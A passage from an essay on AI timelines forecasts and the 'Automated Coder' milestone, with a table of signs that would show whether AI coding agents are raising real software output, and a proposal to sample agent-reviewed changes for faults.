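Forecasters have quickly moved their predicted dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that 2027 would probably bring a harder milestone, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

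Their most important source was METR's assessment, which includes redacted evidence. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speedup by November. Either agents improved far faster than expected or the 1.7 figure is too high, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check which.

The name "Automated Coder" also suggests a fuller replacement of engineers than its definition requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 1 unit of software a month, AI alone could produce 1.5, and the two together could produce 10. The AI would meet the definition, but firing the engineers would still cut the company's output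 by 85%.

### Signs to watch for

Companies could measure several things that would show whether the limits are giving way.

| Measure | Limits giving way | Limits holding |
|---|---|---|
| Human review time per merged change | Falls, while faults and later repairs per feature stay level for a year or more | Stays level, or falls and repairs increase later |
| Completed work compared with pull requests | Both grow at about the same rate | Completed work keeps lagging |
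| Finished work after a model upgrade | The same developers finish more within a few months | Benchmark scores rise and finished work doesn't |
| Work engineers can hand over completely | Well over a fifth | A fifth or less |
| Systems that each on-call engineer looks after | More, with no longer outages | About as many as now |

The first row is the easiest to misread because a company can cut human review by deciding to care less, and the total number of faults can grow even when the rate per change is stable.

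A cheap experiment would avoid part of this problem. A company could have engineers carefully review a random sample of the changes that only agents had reviewed, and count the serious faults. If they found none in 500 changes, the true rate of serious faults would almost certainly be below 0.6%. The company could run the same check on changes that people had approved, to find out whether agents let more faults through. The engineers would still miss some faults, especially those that gradually make code hard to maintain, so the company would also have to follow both groups of changes for a year or two.

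Kwa suggests also measuring how Anthropic's staff now divide their time. If coding still takes about half of it, the elasticity is close to 1 and faster coding will keep raising output. If coding has shrunk to a few per cent, staff spend almost all their time on work that agents haven't taken over, and agents could raise output much further only by doing that work.
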